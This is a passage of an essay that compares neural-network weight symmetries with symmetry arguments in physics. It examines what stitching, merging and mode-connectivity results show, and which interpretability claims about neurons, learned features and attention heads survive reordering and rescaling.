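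The difference is also purely relational, because the back does not have to change. Any front with two neurons at the join fits any back that takes two numbers, so every symmetry of the front preserves the boundary for every state of the front. Greaves and Wallace expected, but did not assume, that only interior symmetries would do this. Networks are an exception because their halves do not have to have matching values where they meet, as the potentials inside and outside a region do. For the same reason, networks have no counterpart to Faraday's cage, where the environment has to change too.

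Gomes's point that the parts can fail to determine the whole also applies. Suppose we know the example's front and back, but each only up to the order and scale of the neurons at the join. We can then infer that the output has the form c₁h1 + c₂h2 with c₁ and c₂ positive, but we can't infer either number, because we don't know how the order and scale used in one half match those used in the other.

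### Measurements that are blind to the swap

The Symmetry Condition requires that nobody can detect the change from within the front. Whether it holds depends on which measurements we allow.

Linear decoding is a common measurement of a hidden layer. A researcher looks for the weighted sum of activations that best predicts some property of the input, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, and records its accuracy. Reordering the neurons can't change this accuracy. If 2a1 + 5a2 was the best predictor before neurons 1 and 2 were swapped, 5a1 + 2a2 makes the same predictions afterwards. The number of active neurons, the largest activation and the distance between two inputs' activation vectors also stay the same. All these measurements are label-free, meaning that they don't depend on how the neurons are numbered.

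If we multiply only the incoming weights of h1 by 10, the activations at (1, 1) change from (1, 1) to (10, 1), and the output rises from 4 to 31. Linear decoding still gives the same results, since we can divide the coefficient for h1 by 10 (provided the fitting method doesn't penalise large coefficients). But the largest activation and the distances between activation vectors change. Rescaling only the incoming weights therefore meets both of Brading and Brown's conditions only if we exclude measurements that depend on the unit of activation.

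A measurement that uses labels can detect even the swap, because the activation of the first neuron at (1, 3) goes from 0 to 3. The same apparent violation of the Symmetry Condition arises for Galileo's ship. Greaves and Wallace remark that isolation is relative to what observers can measure, and that a GPS tracker in Galileo's cabin would have changed the situation. A neuron's number is like a GPS reading because it locates the neuron relative to something outside the front, such as the weights of the back or a stored list. Someone who notices that the first neuron has changed is comparing the new front with a record of the old one, and the two would still match if we had reordered the record too.

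However, multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix leaves the best linear predictor equally accurate, and most of these matrices are not symmetries of a ReLU layer. Equal decoding accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the front parts of two networks differ only by a symmetry.

### Stitching a front to another network's back

In the example, we know how the front and back line up because we did the swapping ourselves. When two networks are trained separately, we don't know in advance how the front of one lines up with the back of the other. Researchers can investigate this by stitching, which joins the two halves with a small adjustable layer.

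Godfrey and colleagues used this method on pairs of small convolutional networks that differed in their random initial weights. The networks classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, with about 91.3% accuracy. For each of 32 pairs, they froze both networks, connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other with a stitching layer, and trained only that layer. They defined the stitching penalty as the average accuracy of the two original networks minus the accuracy of the stitched network.

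Of the several kinds of stitching layer tested, one could be any affine map (a linear map plus a constant), and it nearly recovered the original accuracy. Another could only reorder the channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) and multiply each by a positive number, which are the symmetries of a ReLU layer. With this restricted layer, the accuracy penalty was below about 10 percentage points at every layer but one.

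To test whether any layer with so few adjustable numbers could do as well, Godfrey and colleagues tried low-rank matrices, which have more continuous freedom. In a layer with 64 channels, there are 64 scales to choose, while a rank-1 matrix has 127 free parameters. The low-rank layers did significantly worse. They also checked that the large number of possible orderings does not reverse the comparison. Order and scale therefore seem to account for much of the difference between the networks' hidden layers.

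Symmetries do not account for all of the penalty. If two networks differed only by a symmetry, the right reordering and rescaling would remove the penalty completely, as Godfrey and colleagues prove. The remaining penalty suggests that separately trained networks are not just reordered copies of each other, though some of it may come from the approximation used to search for an ordering.

Comparing activations directly gives a similar result. The researchers scaled each neuron's activations to a standard length, found the reordering of neurons that brought the two networks closest, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.62 at the third layer and 0.44 at the tenth. When they allowed any rotation, not only reorderings, the scores rose to 0.77 and 0.51. A measure that allows rotations ignores more of the differences between the networks, so the higher scores do not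 show that the networks are more alike than the lower scores indicate.

### Averaging two networks

Merging combines two networks with the same architecture by averaging their weights, position by position. It is attractive because the merged network takes no more compute to run than either of the two. But merging can fail even if both networks compute the same function. Averaging the original and swapped settings of the example network gives both neurons the incoming weights (1, 0) and the outgoing weight 2, so the merged network computes 4 × ReLU(x1). At the input (2, 0) it outputs 8, whereas both settings output 12. If we undo the swap first, the two settings are identical and their average is the original network.

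When two networks are merged, we can treat one as the ship and the other as the shore. Reordering one network's neurons leaves its own outputs unchanged but changes the merged network's outputs, so both of Brading and Brown's conditions hold.

Researchers measure how badly merging fails by the loss barrier. If L is the loss and θ₁ and θ₂ are the two weight settings, the barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

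L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

It measures how much worse the blends are than we would expect from the originals. If it is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, become linearly connected once their hidden neurons are suitably reordered. The formal statement applies only to sufficiently wide networks. It leaves out rescaling because training tends to favour particular scales, while all orderings are equally likely.

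Their evidence was indirect, since they could not search all the orderings. They trained more than 3,000 networks and compared the barriers between separately trained networks with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network. The two were similar, as we would expect if separately trained networks differed only in the order of their neurons, but other differences could also produce barriers of a similar height. Their proof covers only a wide network with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights.

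*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for linear networks with invertible weights, a path of minimum loss connects any two of the best solutions after suitable reordering of neurons, although the path need not be straight. Reordering helps here because the best solutions form separate pieces, and swapping two neurons can move a network from one piece to another.

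*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) tested the conjecture more directly by searching for good orderings. Its fastest method uses only the weights, reordering the neurons of network B so that B's weights are as close as possible to network A's. Finding the best ordering exactly is computationally intractable for deeper networks, so the method improves the ordering one layer at a time. It usually finishes within seconds or minutes.

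Matching removed the barrier completely for networks trained on MNIST and for wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, it lowered the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also trained two networks on different parts of CIFAR-100. One saw 20% of the examples from the first fifty classes and 80% from the last fifty, and the other saw the remaining examples. After matching, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy.

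### Networks built with fewer symmetries

If neuron order causes most of the barrier, networks whose neurons can't change places should merge without any matching. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* by building such networks. In their more successful design, some of each neuron's incoming weights stay fixed at random values throughout training, and which weights are fixed differs from neuron to neuron. Any two networks they merged had the same fixed weights in the same places, so a neuron's position could mean the same thing in both.

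They measured barriers in test loss at the midpoint, where α is ½:

| Network and data | Standard, no matching | Standard, Git Re-Basin | Fewer symmetries, no matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.188 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 0.934 |
| Residual network 8 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, citation data | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.095 |

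The last column is good evidence that symmetries cause much of the barrier in standard networks, but it isn't conclusive, because fixing weights may change training in other ways. Lim and colleagues mention this possibility and two others, that Git Re-Basin may miss the best ordering and that symmetries other than reordering may matter. Their second design, which replaces the activation function with one that mixes the neurons, lowered the barriers less than Git Re-Basin did.

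*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) explains why removing the exact symmetries may not be enough. Suppose one pixel is always a hundredth as bright as another. A neuron that has no access to the brighter pixel can match one that has access by giving the dimmer pixel a weight 100 times as large. The neurons would behave differently on images in which the two pixels varied independently, but the data contains no such images. The two neurons can therefore exchange roles even though the architecture has no exact symmetry.

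However, a neuron may need larger weights for some roles than for others, and Bürgin and colleagues use the size of these weights to measure the difficulty of an exchange. Training tends to favour small weights, so a neuron will tend to have the same role in every run only if other assignments of roles would require much larger weights. This fits a finding by Lim and colleagues, who had to make their fixed weights much larger than ordinary initial weights for the method to work well. Neurons can therefore be interchangeable to different degrees on real data, even though an exact parameter symmetry either holds or fails.

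Neurons may also line up because two networks share part of their training. Entezari and colleagues note in a slide presentation that such networks are linearly connected without any reordering. The shared stage presumably determines each neuron's role before the networks diverge.

### Where matching falls short

Even the strongest results for matching have limits. Ainsworth and colleagues found that matching did not remove the barrier between narrow residual networks, or between networks early in their training. They also constructed two solutions that no reordering connects, though ordinary training would not have found them. This shows that whether matching works depends on how networks are trained as well as on their architecture.

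Failed searches can't refute the conjecture, because a network such as ResNet50 has about 10^55109 orderings of its units and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that linear relations other than reorderings also connect the hidden layers of separately trained networks. The stitching results support this, since an unrestricted affine layer did better than reordering and rescaling.

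According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), existing evidence supports only a weak version of the conjecture, in which each pair of networks has its own suitable reordering. In the strong version, one reordering of each network would make it compatible with all the others. The paper offers the first evidence that this may be possible under some conditions, reporting that barriers between three networks shrink as the networks get wider. However, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* reports that in two-layer ReLU networks, the barrier left after matching falls, rises and then falls again as width increases, a pattern known as double descent.

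Reordering attention heads is not enough to align two transformers. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), Tran, Bui and colleagues merged transformers after resetting the first attention layer and retraining only that layer. Matching only the heads left the loss barrier at roughly 60 to 90% of its original height. Also matching the coordinates inside each head reduced it to between 7 and 12%.

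This experiment shows how merging two networks by averaging their weights differs from joining the front of one to the back of another. Both versions of the retrained layer had to work with the same frozen later layers. The order of the heads and the coordinates inside them are interior to the retrained layer, so changing them would make no difference downstream. They still affect the average, because averaging pairs all the weights by position, including those away from the join. Whether a symmetry is interior can therefore depend on how the networks are combined.

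When Tran and colleagues reset and retrained entire models, they found linear connectivity only on small datasets. They did not find it on ImageNet or three large text datasets, even after trying many head orderings and random seeds. They do not treat this as a refutation, because nobody has a complete account of the symmetries across all the layers of a deep transformer, or a general way to prove that a given matching is the best one.

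These failures are evidence against the claim that neuron order is the only important difference between trained networks, but not against the much weaker claim that order matters when merging them.

### Whether a half-swapped network is merely another network

A critic may object that swapping only the front produces another network, with different weights and a different function. On this view, the change in output from 3 to 9 is a behaviour-level fact about the new function, and the experiment provides no information about the order of the neurons in the original network.

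Transforming one part of a network and not the rest produces a different network, just as moving the ship relative to the shore produces a different situation. Direct empirical significance has always required such a difference. The case is special because each part, taken alone, is the same as before.

Most changes to the weights do not have this feature. Suppose we leave the order alone and change the weight 2 in h1 to 5. At (1, 3) the activations become (2, 3), and the output is 3 × 2 + 3 = 9, the same as after the swap. But a label-free measurement of the front can now detect the change, because two neurons are active instead of the one that was active both originally and after the swap.

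The critic could respond that a neuron's number is an internal property of the front, so the swap does change the front, but this doesn't help defend the emptiness argument. If so, the number is a real property, and the argument is wrong to dismiss it. If the number is not an internal property, the swap is a relational difference that we can observe.

It does limit what the experiment establishes. The output depends on which neuron has which outgoing weight, and reordering the whole network doesn't change that. We could describe this pairing without numbering the neurons by saying that the neuron that computes ReLU(2x1 − x2) has the larger outgoing weight. (Rescaling could change which weight is larger, so a fully invariant version would have to use the products of weights along paths.) Rovelli makes a similar concession about gauge-dependent quantities. A neuron's number is useful for connecting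 one part of the network to another, but it adds nothing to what either part computes.

Two disputes from the physics debate are easier to settle for neural networks. Philosophers disagree about whether half of an electron beam is a subsystem, but a network's front is more clearly one, because we can save it in a separate file and run it without the back. Networks also support Murgueitio Ramírez's criticism of Friederich's proof. Applying the swap to both the front and the back's incoming weights leaves the combined network as it was. It does not follow that the front alone is in the same state as before in Friederich's sense, because it gives a different output when connected to the old back.

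### Two ships or two descriptions of one ship

The comparison with physics fails in one important respect, because we can read a network's weights but can't measure the absolute velocity of a ship or the absolute potential at a point. In the example network, the first row of W₁ is (2, −1) in the original setting and (0, 1) in the swapped one, so an engineer could tell the two files apart without running either network. Loading them also puts a computer's memory into different physical states.

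On the usual view, a boost of the whole universe only redescribes it. Two weight settings in the same orbit are more like two ships moving at different constant velocities, which are distinct even though every experiment in the cabin has the same result on both.

The emptiness argument wrongly assumes that we can observe only a network's outputs. A trained network on a computer is also a physical object whose weights help produce those outputs, and anyone who reads the file observes the weights directly. The reply that a saved weight belongs to just one of many equivalent descriptions is reasonable if we want to describe only the network's function.

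This gives variant claims some empirical content, but it doesn't make them interesting. The claim that a murder happens on page 212 of a novel is true of one edition and false of another. A reader can check it, but learns almost nothing about the plot. A neuron's number in an ordinary network is similar. Ainsworth and colleagues note that which of the equivalent orderings training reaches depends only on the random seed. If the same neuron is number 37 in one run and number 112 in the next, the difference comes from the seed, and we learn nothing from it about how the network classifies photographs.

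### The measurements a claim may answer to

Researchers usually care more about what a weight does than where it is stored, and they have several ways to measure what it does. The classification below sorts these measurements by what happens to each one when we apply a symmetry to the whole network under study. The classification is new, but most of the facts in it are familiar.

| Measurement | After reordering | After rescaling |
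|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Same result | Same result |
| Internal intervention: setting a neuron to zero | Same result if we keep track of the neuron | Same result |
| Internal intervention: setting a neuron to a fixed non-zero value | Same result if we keep track of the neuron | Different result |
| Joining to another network, with no adjustment | Generally a different result | Generally a different result |
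| Further training | Same result if we keep track of the neurons | Generally a different result |
| Effects of finite-precision arithmetic | Slight differences in rounding are possible | Large factors can cause errors |

Internal interventions need the most care, because their results can depend on small details of the procedure. At the input (1, 1), setting the first neuron to zero lowers the output from 4 to 1 in the original example network, but from 4 to 3 in the swapped network. The results agree if we set the neuron that computes ReLU(2x1 − x2) to zero in both networks, which makes the measurement equivariant. Rescaling doesn't change the result of this intervention, because zero multiplied by any scale factor is still zero. But if we set that neuron's activation to 5, the output is 16 in the original network and 2.5 in the rescaled one.

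The table's entry for joining covers both stitching and merging, and it assumes that the other network stays unchanged. A trainable stitching layer can compensate for a reordering or rescaling, so the result depends on how much freedom the researcher gives that layer. Bürgin and colleagues point out that if two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, further training with gradient-based methods preserves that relationship. Rescaled networks can respond differently to the same training. Separately, the symmetries are exact only in ideal arithmetic, and computers round each number to limited precision.

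Two networks can match on some of these measurements and differ on others. The original and rescaled settings of the example network have the same outputs and respond identically when we set a neuron to zero, but they can diverge if we train them further. A claim that a neuron or weight "matters" is therefore hard to test until the researcher says which measurement could show it is wrong.

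## Claims about individual neurons

The claim "Neuron 37 detects curves" combines a neuron's position in a list with a description of what that neuron responds to. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the position, and rescaling changes the size of the neuron's activations. Neither affects the description, as long as it doesn't depend on the unit of activation.

### Claims without a neuron number

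If a reordering moves the curve detector from position 37 to position 112, "neuron 37 detects curves" becomes false, but "some neuron in this layer detects curves" stays true. The second claim is invariant because it is about the layer's neurons as a collection. In the example network, "some neuron is active exactly when 2x1 is greater than x2" is true of the original, swapped and rescaled settings.

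We can restate claims about several neurons in the same way. The finding by Shilov and colleagues becomes the claim that deleting some set of nine neurons makes the model treat a plural noun as singular. For connections, we can claim that a neuron that detects curves has a positive weight to one that detects circles. Rescaling does not change the sign of the weight either, since ReLU allows only positive scaling factors.

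The restated claim is easier to satisfy than the original. A layer can have thousands of neurons, so one will pass a loose test by chance. The claim therefore needs either a strict test or a comparison with what chance would produce.

### Claims without a unit of activation

At the inputs (1, 3), (1, 1) and (2, 1), the activation of h1 is 0, 1 and 3 in the original example network and 0, 10 and 30 in the rescaled one. The same two inputs activate the neuron in both networks, and (2, 1) activates it three times as strongly as (1, 1). Rescaling therefore does not change any measure relative to the neuron's own range, including ranks, percentiles and correlations. Cammarata and colleagues used such a measure when they reported a neuron's response to curves in standard deviations.

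Comparisons of raw activations across neurons are not invariant under rescaling. At the input (1, 1.5), h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 1.5, so h2 has the stronger response. After the rescaling, h1 is 5 and has the stronger response.

This problem also affects many current language models, although their activation functions are usually smooth relatives of ReLU that have no rescaling symmetry of their own. Each transformer layer contains a small feedforward network called an MLP. In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the activation of an MLP neuron is a product,

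a = σ(g) × u

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the layer's inputs. No activation function applies to u. We can therefore multiply the weights for u by 10 and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by 10, and the model's output stays the same. The factor can even be negative, in which case the activation changes sign.

In such models, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) selects the neurons with the largest activations in a layer, typically around 64. Rescaling a neuron can change whether it is selected without changing the model's output. The selection may still work well in practice, because training probably gives most neurons comparable scales. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector before ranking would make the selection invariant to rescaling. Sign changes are less of a problem because the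 method treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, and a sign change only swaps them.

### The effect of deleting a neuron

Deleting a neuron means setting its activation to zero on every input. We can check on the example network that rescaling does not alter the result:

| Input | (h1, h2), original | (h1, h2), rescaled | Output of both | Original without h1 | Rescaled without h1 |
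|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (30, 1) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Deleting a neuron removes the product of its activation and each outgoing weight from the next layer's sums. Rescaling leaves these products unchanged, so the deletion has the same effect on all later calculations in the original and rescaled networks. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the effect either, as long as we keep track of which one to delete. The claim "Some neuron in this layer detects curves, and deleting it lowers accuracy on round objects by 5 points" is therefore invariant, and an experiment could falsify it.

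Many researchers replace an activation with its average over a dataset instead of with zero. Rescaling doesn't change the effect of this replacement either, because it multiplies the average by the same factor as the activation.

For sigmoid neurons, replacing the activation with its average is better than deleting the neuron by setting its activation to zero. The sigmoid has an additional symmetry that changes an activation h, which lies between 0 and 1, into 1 − h and corrects the next layer's bias. Setting the activation to zero after this change is equivalent to setting it to 1 before, so deletion has a different effect in the two networks. Using the average has the same effect in both, because an average of m becomes 1 − m, which makes the same contribution as before. The effect of deletion is therefore invariant for ReLU neurons but not for sigmoid neurons.

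### Why the neuron axes are special in a ReLU layer

The results so far show that claims about neurons can remain true under the symmetries. Godfrey and colleagues prove the stronger result that the matrices that can be applied before or after ReLU with the same effect, which are permutations combined with positive scalings, are exactly those that map the set of neuron rays onto itself (Theorem 3.3).

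A neuron's ray is the set of activation vectors in which that neuron's activation is zero or positive and every other neuron's is zero. For a layer of two neurons, the rays are the right half of the horizontal axis and the upper half of the vertical axis. The stabiliser of a set of rays is the group of invertible matrices that map the set onto itself, possibly exchanging rays. Rescaling h1 by a positive factor maps each ray onto itself, and swapping the neurons exchanges the two rays, so both operations are in the stabiliser. A 45-degree rotation is not, because it moves both rays off the axes.

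The proof uses the fact that a matrix sends the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere to its i-th column. If the matrix sends every neuron ray to a neuron ray, each column has a single non-zero entry, and that entry is positive. Because the matrix is invertible, these entries are in different rows, so the matrix only reorders and rescales the neurons. Conversely, every such matrix sends neuron rays to neuron rays.

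Conversely, if the whole group maps some finite set of rays onto itself, every ray in the set lies along a neuron's axis, in its positive or negative direction. Such a set can't include the ray through (1, 1), for example, because rescaling the first neuron by increasing powers of 10 sends that ray to the rays through (10, 1), (100, 1), (1,000, 1) and infinitely many others.

A researcher can therefore identify the neuron axes of a ReLU layer without knowing the values of its weights. This removes one reason for calling the choice of neurons arbitrary. Godfrey and colleagues speculate that it could justify the common practice of interpreting single neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of them, but they say this needs testing.

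Claims about other directions can still have empirical content under the theorem. If the combination h1 + h2 tracks brightness in the original network, h1/10 + h2 tracks it in the rescaled one, so the claim is equivariant. The second half of the theorem fails for GELU, which allows only permutations. Swapping the two neurons leaves the ray through (1, 1) unchanged, so the symmetries no longer single out the neuron axes.

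A preserved axis need not be meaningful. The theorem depends only on the activation function, so it also applies to a network with random, untrained weights, whose neurons may detect nothing recognisable. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained neurons have recognisable meanings.

### What happens when researchers rotate a layer

Early experiments suggested that individual neurons were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked at the images that most strongly activated single neurons in a digit classifier and in AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs. The images for each neuron had something in common, such as a round stroke in the lower half of a digit, but so did the images that scored highest on random combinations of neurons. Szegedy and colleagues concluded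 that "the natural basis is not better than a random basis" for inspecting a layer.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced visual inspection with a score. They used images in which people had labelled the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, legs or the colour red. For each neuron, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%. For each concept, they divided the area where these places overlapped the labelled regions by the total area that either covered. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. A layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector.

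This score is invariant under the symmetries of a ReLU layer. Each neuron has its own threshold, so the scale of its activations doesn't matter, and the number of concepts counted doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. The score can change under a rotation, which is not a symmetry of the layer.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotated layer contained the same information, since a later layer could undo the rotation and leave every classification unchanged. The comparison also controls for chance matches, because the researchers tested the same number of directions against the same concepts both times. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer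 version of the study, reports a significant drop in both of the networks tested.

These results are compatible with what Szegedy and colleagues saw. Images with similar content tend to have similar activation vectors, so the few images at the far end of any direction may well resemble one another. Bau and colleagues used a harder test that required a match with a labelled concept across the whole dataset, and about a fifth of the detected concepts still passed after the rotation. Random directions can therefore look meaningful, but they match recognisable concepts much less often than neurons do. The test cannot detect unlabelled concepts in either neurons or rotated directions.

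Godfrey and colleagues repeated the experiment on three image classifiers to test whether the activation function was responsible. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each residual block, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units. In a ResNet-50 trained without that final ReLU, the number stayed the same. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at the block output, the number rose.

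The contrast between the two versions of ResNet-50 is good evidence that ReLU helps to align concepts with neurons, since the designs are otherwise alike. It is not decisive, because the networks without the activation function had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so rotation had less room to reduce the number. The rise in ConvNeXt is also unexplained, since rotation should have made no difference if all axes were equivalent.

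### Neurons and learned features in language models

Recent debate about language models has mostly compared neurons with learned directions rather than random ones. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as widespread. A popular response is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned collection.

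*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports 2024 work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each from examples, then used it to predict activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable by this measure. They were also more specific, while the neurons researchers inspected by hand typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

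A neuron can have several meanings and still be a good unit for tracing how a model computes something. In their study of singular and plural verbs, Arora and colleagues tested small sets of components by replacing every component outside each set with its average activation and checking whether the model still preferred the right verb. When they ranked components with an improved method, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve this preference almost perfectly. Sets built from sparse-autoencoder features were about the same size.

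Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because researchers took the MLP's outputs as the "neurons". An MLP multiplies its hidden activations by a final weight matrix and applies no activation function to the result, so nothing in the MLP singles out the coordinates of its output. Arora and colleagues found that sets built from output coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as sets built from hidden neurons. We would expect this if the activation function makes neurons useful units. They ranked neurons by the change in activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that activation. This ranking is also invariant to rescaling, which multiplies one of these quantities by a factor and divides the other by the same factor.

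Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many features learned by transcoders closely match single neurons. A transcoder approximates an MLP layer using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. They called a transcoder unit a neuron feature if its input and output weights both pointed in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron in the original model. In late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features accounted for between 58% and 83% of all feature activations, and the share was highest in the largest model.

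These percentages are not strictly invariant to rescaling u. The researchers define a neuron's input direction by adding or subtracting the weight vectors for u and g, so rescaling u changes the direction of the result. Scaling the two vectors to the same length first would remove this dependence.

The comparison between neurons and transcoder features explains some of the disagreement between earlier studies. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they did noticeably worse in samples from the full range of activations. A claim that a neuron detects something may therefore be accurate for its strongest activations and misleading for the rest, so it should state which range it covers.

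Learned features also capture some things that no single neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that respond to particular pairs of words. For about 76% of 1,500 pairs, the best transcoder feature had the target pair in the text that activated it most, whereas the best neuron almost never did. In another example, a model translating the Russian word for "red" used three polysemantic neurons, and transcoder features that mixed a few neurons gave a cleaner "red" signal. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes features built from groups of neurons. These features score as well as sparse autoencoders on interpretability tests, and the same neurons contribute to several features.

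On this evidence, "this neuron detects X" is a testable claim that is true of some neurons and false of others, so there is no support for a general rule that neurons are the right or wrong units.

### What remains of Shalizi's objection

Shalizi's example was a network with a unit for somebody's grandmother's face, even though equivalent networks have no such unit. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* recommends the paper by Godfrey and colleagues but says its conclusion about interpretation "sounds exactly backwards to me". It also concedes that their findings call for another look.

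The rotation problem does not arise for the hidden layers of a ReLU network. Every network produced by reordering and rescaling the neurons still has a unit that responds to the grandmother's face, although it may not be number 37. (Networks with spare neurons can be equivalent in other ways, for example by splitting one neuron's contribution between two.) The rotation problem still applies to layers without an activation function.

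The other half of the objection is that the face has its own unit only by luck. We can't test this using the symmetries, because two networks trained from different random seeds generally compute slightly different functions and so are not in the same orbit. We have to train more networks and check whether they also have a unit for the face.

Whether it matters that a neuron arose by chance in training depends on the scope of the claim. "This network has a neuron that detects curves" can be true, and useful for monitoring or repairing that network, even if no other training run produces one. Similarly, a surgeon needs to know if a patient's heart is on the right side of the chest, even though most people's hearts aren't. "Networks trained this way have a neuron that detects curves" is a broader claim, and examining a single network isn't enough to establish it.

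### How often neurons recur across seeds

*Convergent Learning* (2015) examined whether a reordering could match the units of separately trained networks one to one. Later studies found partial matches in image classifiers. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) examined whether networks converge on similar neurons or share only an overall geometry, with arbitrary axes. The neurons of different networks lined up better than chance, even across different architectures or training data.

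In language models, close matches between individual neurons are rare. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. For each neuron, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated best with its own over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other copy, which approximates a rotation. They counted a neuron as universal if its average best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. Neither symmetry affects this test, because reordering or rescaling neurons doesn't change their best correlations.

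Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in Pythia-160M, another small model. The neurons that passed usually had clear interpretations. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text.

These percentages depend heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used a similar test on pairs of small GPT-2 models that were three quarters of the way through training. They found that 5.7% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. They also report that deleting the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while deleting all the others, about 94% of the total,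 had little effect. This result is surprising enough to need replication.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that neurons must recur across networks under certain conditions. They consider two ReLU networks whose sums before the activation function agree up to an affine map at two consecutive layers. Each neuron the task uses in the first of these layers then has a counterpart in the other network, up to order and scale. A neuron is used if the data includes inputs on both sides of the point where its sum is zero, and if its outgoing weights are not all zero. In the proof, each used neuron's ReLU puts a bend in the next layer's sums. An affine map cannot remove this bend, so the two networks must bend in the same places.

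Yamins and Nayebi also show that networks with no redundant neurons that agree at the final layer generally agree at the earlier layers too. They leave open whether real networks have no redundant neurons. The stitching experiments suggest that the match is only approximate. The low counts in GPT-2 also suggest this, though GPT-2 uses GELU and the main theorems cover ReLU and softplus, which is smooth like GELU.

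*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an axis that reappears in independently trained systems from one that lines up with an interpretable property. Evidence for one is at most indirect evidence for the other. An axis could reappear in every network and still respond to a mixture that nobody can name, and a neuron with an obvious meaning might exist in only one network.

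Learned features can also vary with the random seed used to train the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of the same model, changing only the transcoder's seed. With about 32,000 units per transcoder, roughly 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million units, only about 22,000 had a match. Most of the remaining features were products of a particular transcoder run. A claim about a learned feature can therefore depend on both the model's seed and the transcoder's, while a claim about a neuron depends only on the model's.

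## Claims about attention heads and residual-stream coordinates

Claims about neurons still hold after the neurons are reordered and rescaled because ReLU singles out the neuron axes. Most other vectors in a transformer have no activation function acting on their coordinates. These include queries, keys, values and the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The sample claim "this query coordinate tracks plurals" therefore needs a separate test.

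### What one head computes

Let x be the residual-stream vector of the token that is gathering information, and y the vector of a token it may gather from. An attention head computes

query q = W_Q x, key k = W_K y, value v = W_V y

The score is q·k, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The head multiplies the weighted average of the values by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream of the token that supplied q.

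Suppose the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 1). The score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. If we multiply the first row of W_Q by 10 and divide the first row of W_K by 10, the query becomes (10, 2) and the key becomes (0.3, 1). The score is still 3 + 2 = 5, but the largest query coordinate is now the first instead of the second.

Any invertible matrix M can replace the factor of 10. If q becomes Mq and k becomes (Mᵀ)⁻¹k, the two matrices cancel in the score. Similarly, we can multiply W_V by an invertible matrix N on the left and W_O by N⁻¹ on the right without changing the head's output. The query-key and value-output pairs each behave like a network without activation functions, whose symmetries include every invertible matrix.

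These changes can mix coordinates as well as rescale them. If M adds the second query coordinate to the first, the query (1, 2) becomes (3, 2) and the key (3, 1) becomes (3, −2). The score is 9 − 4 = 5.

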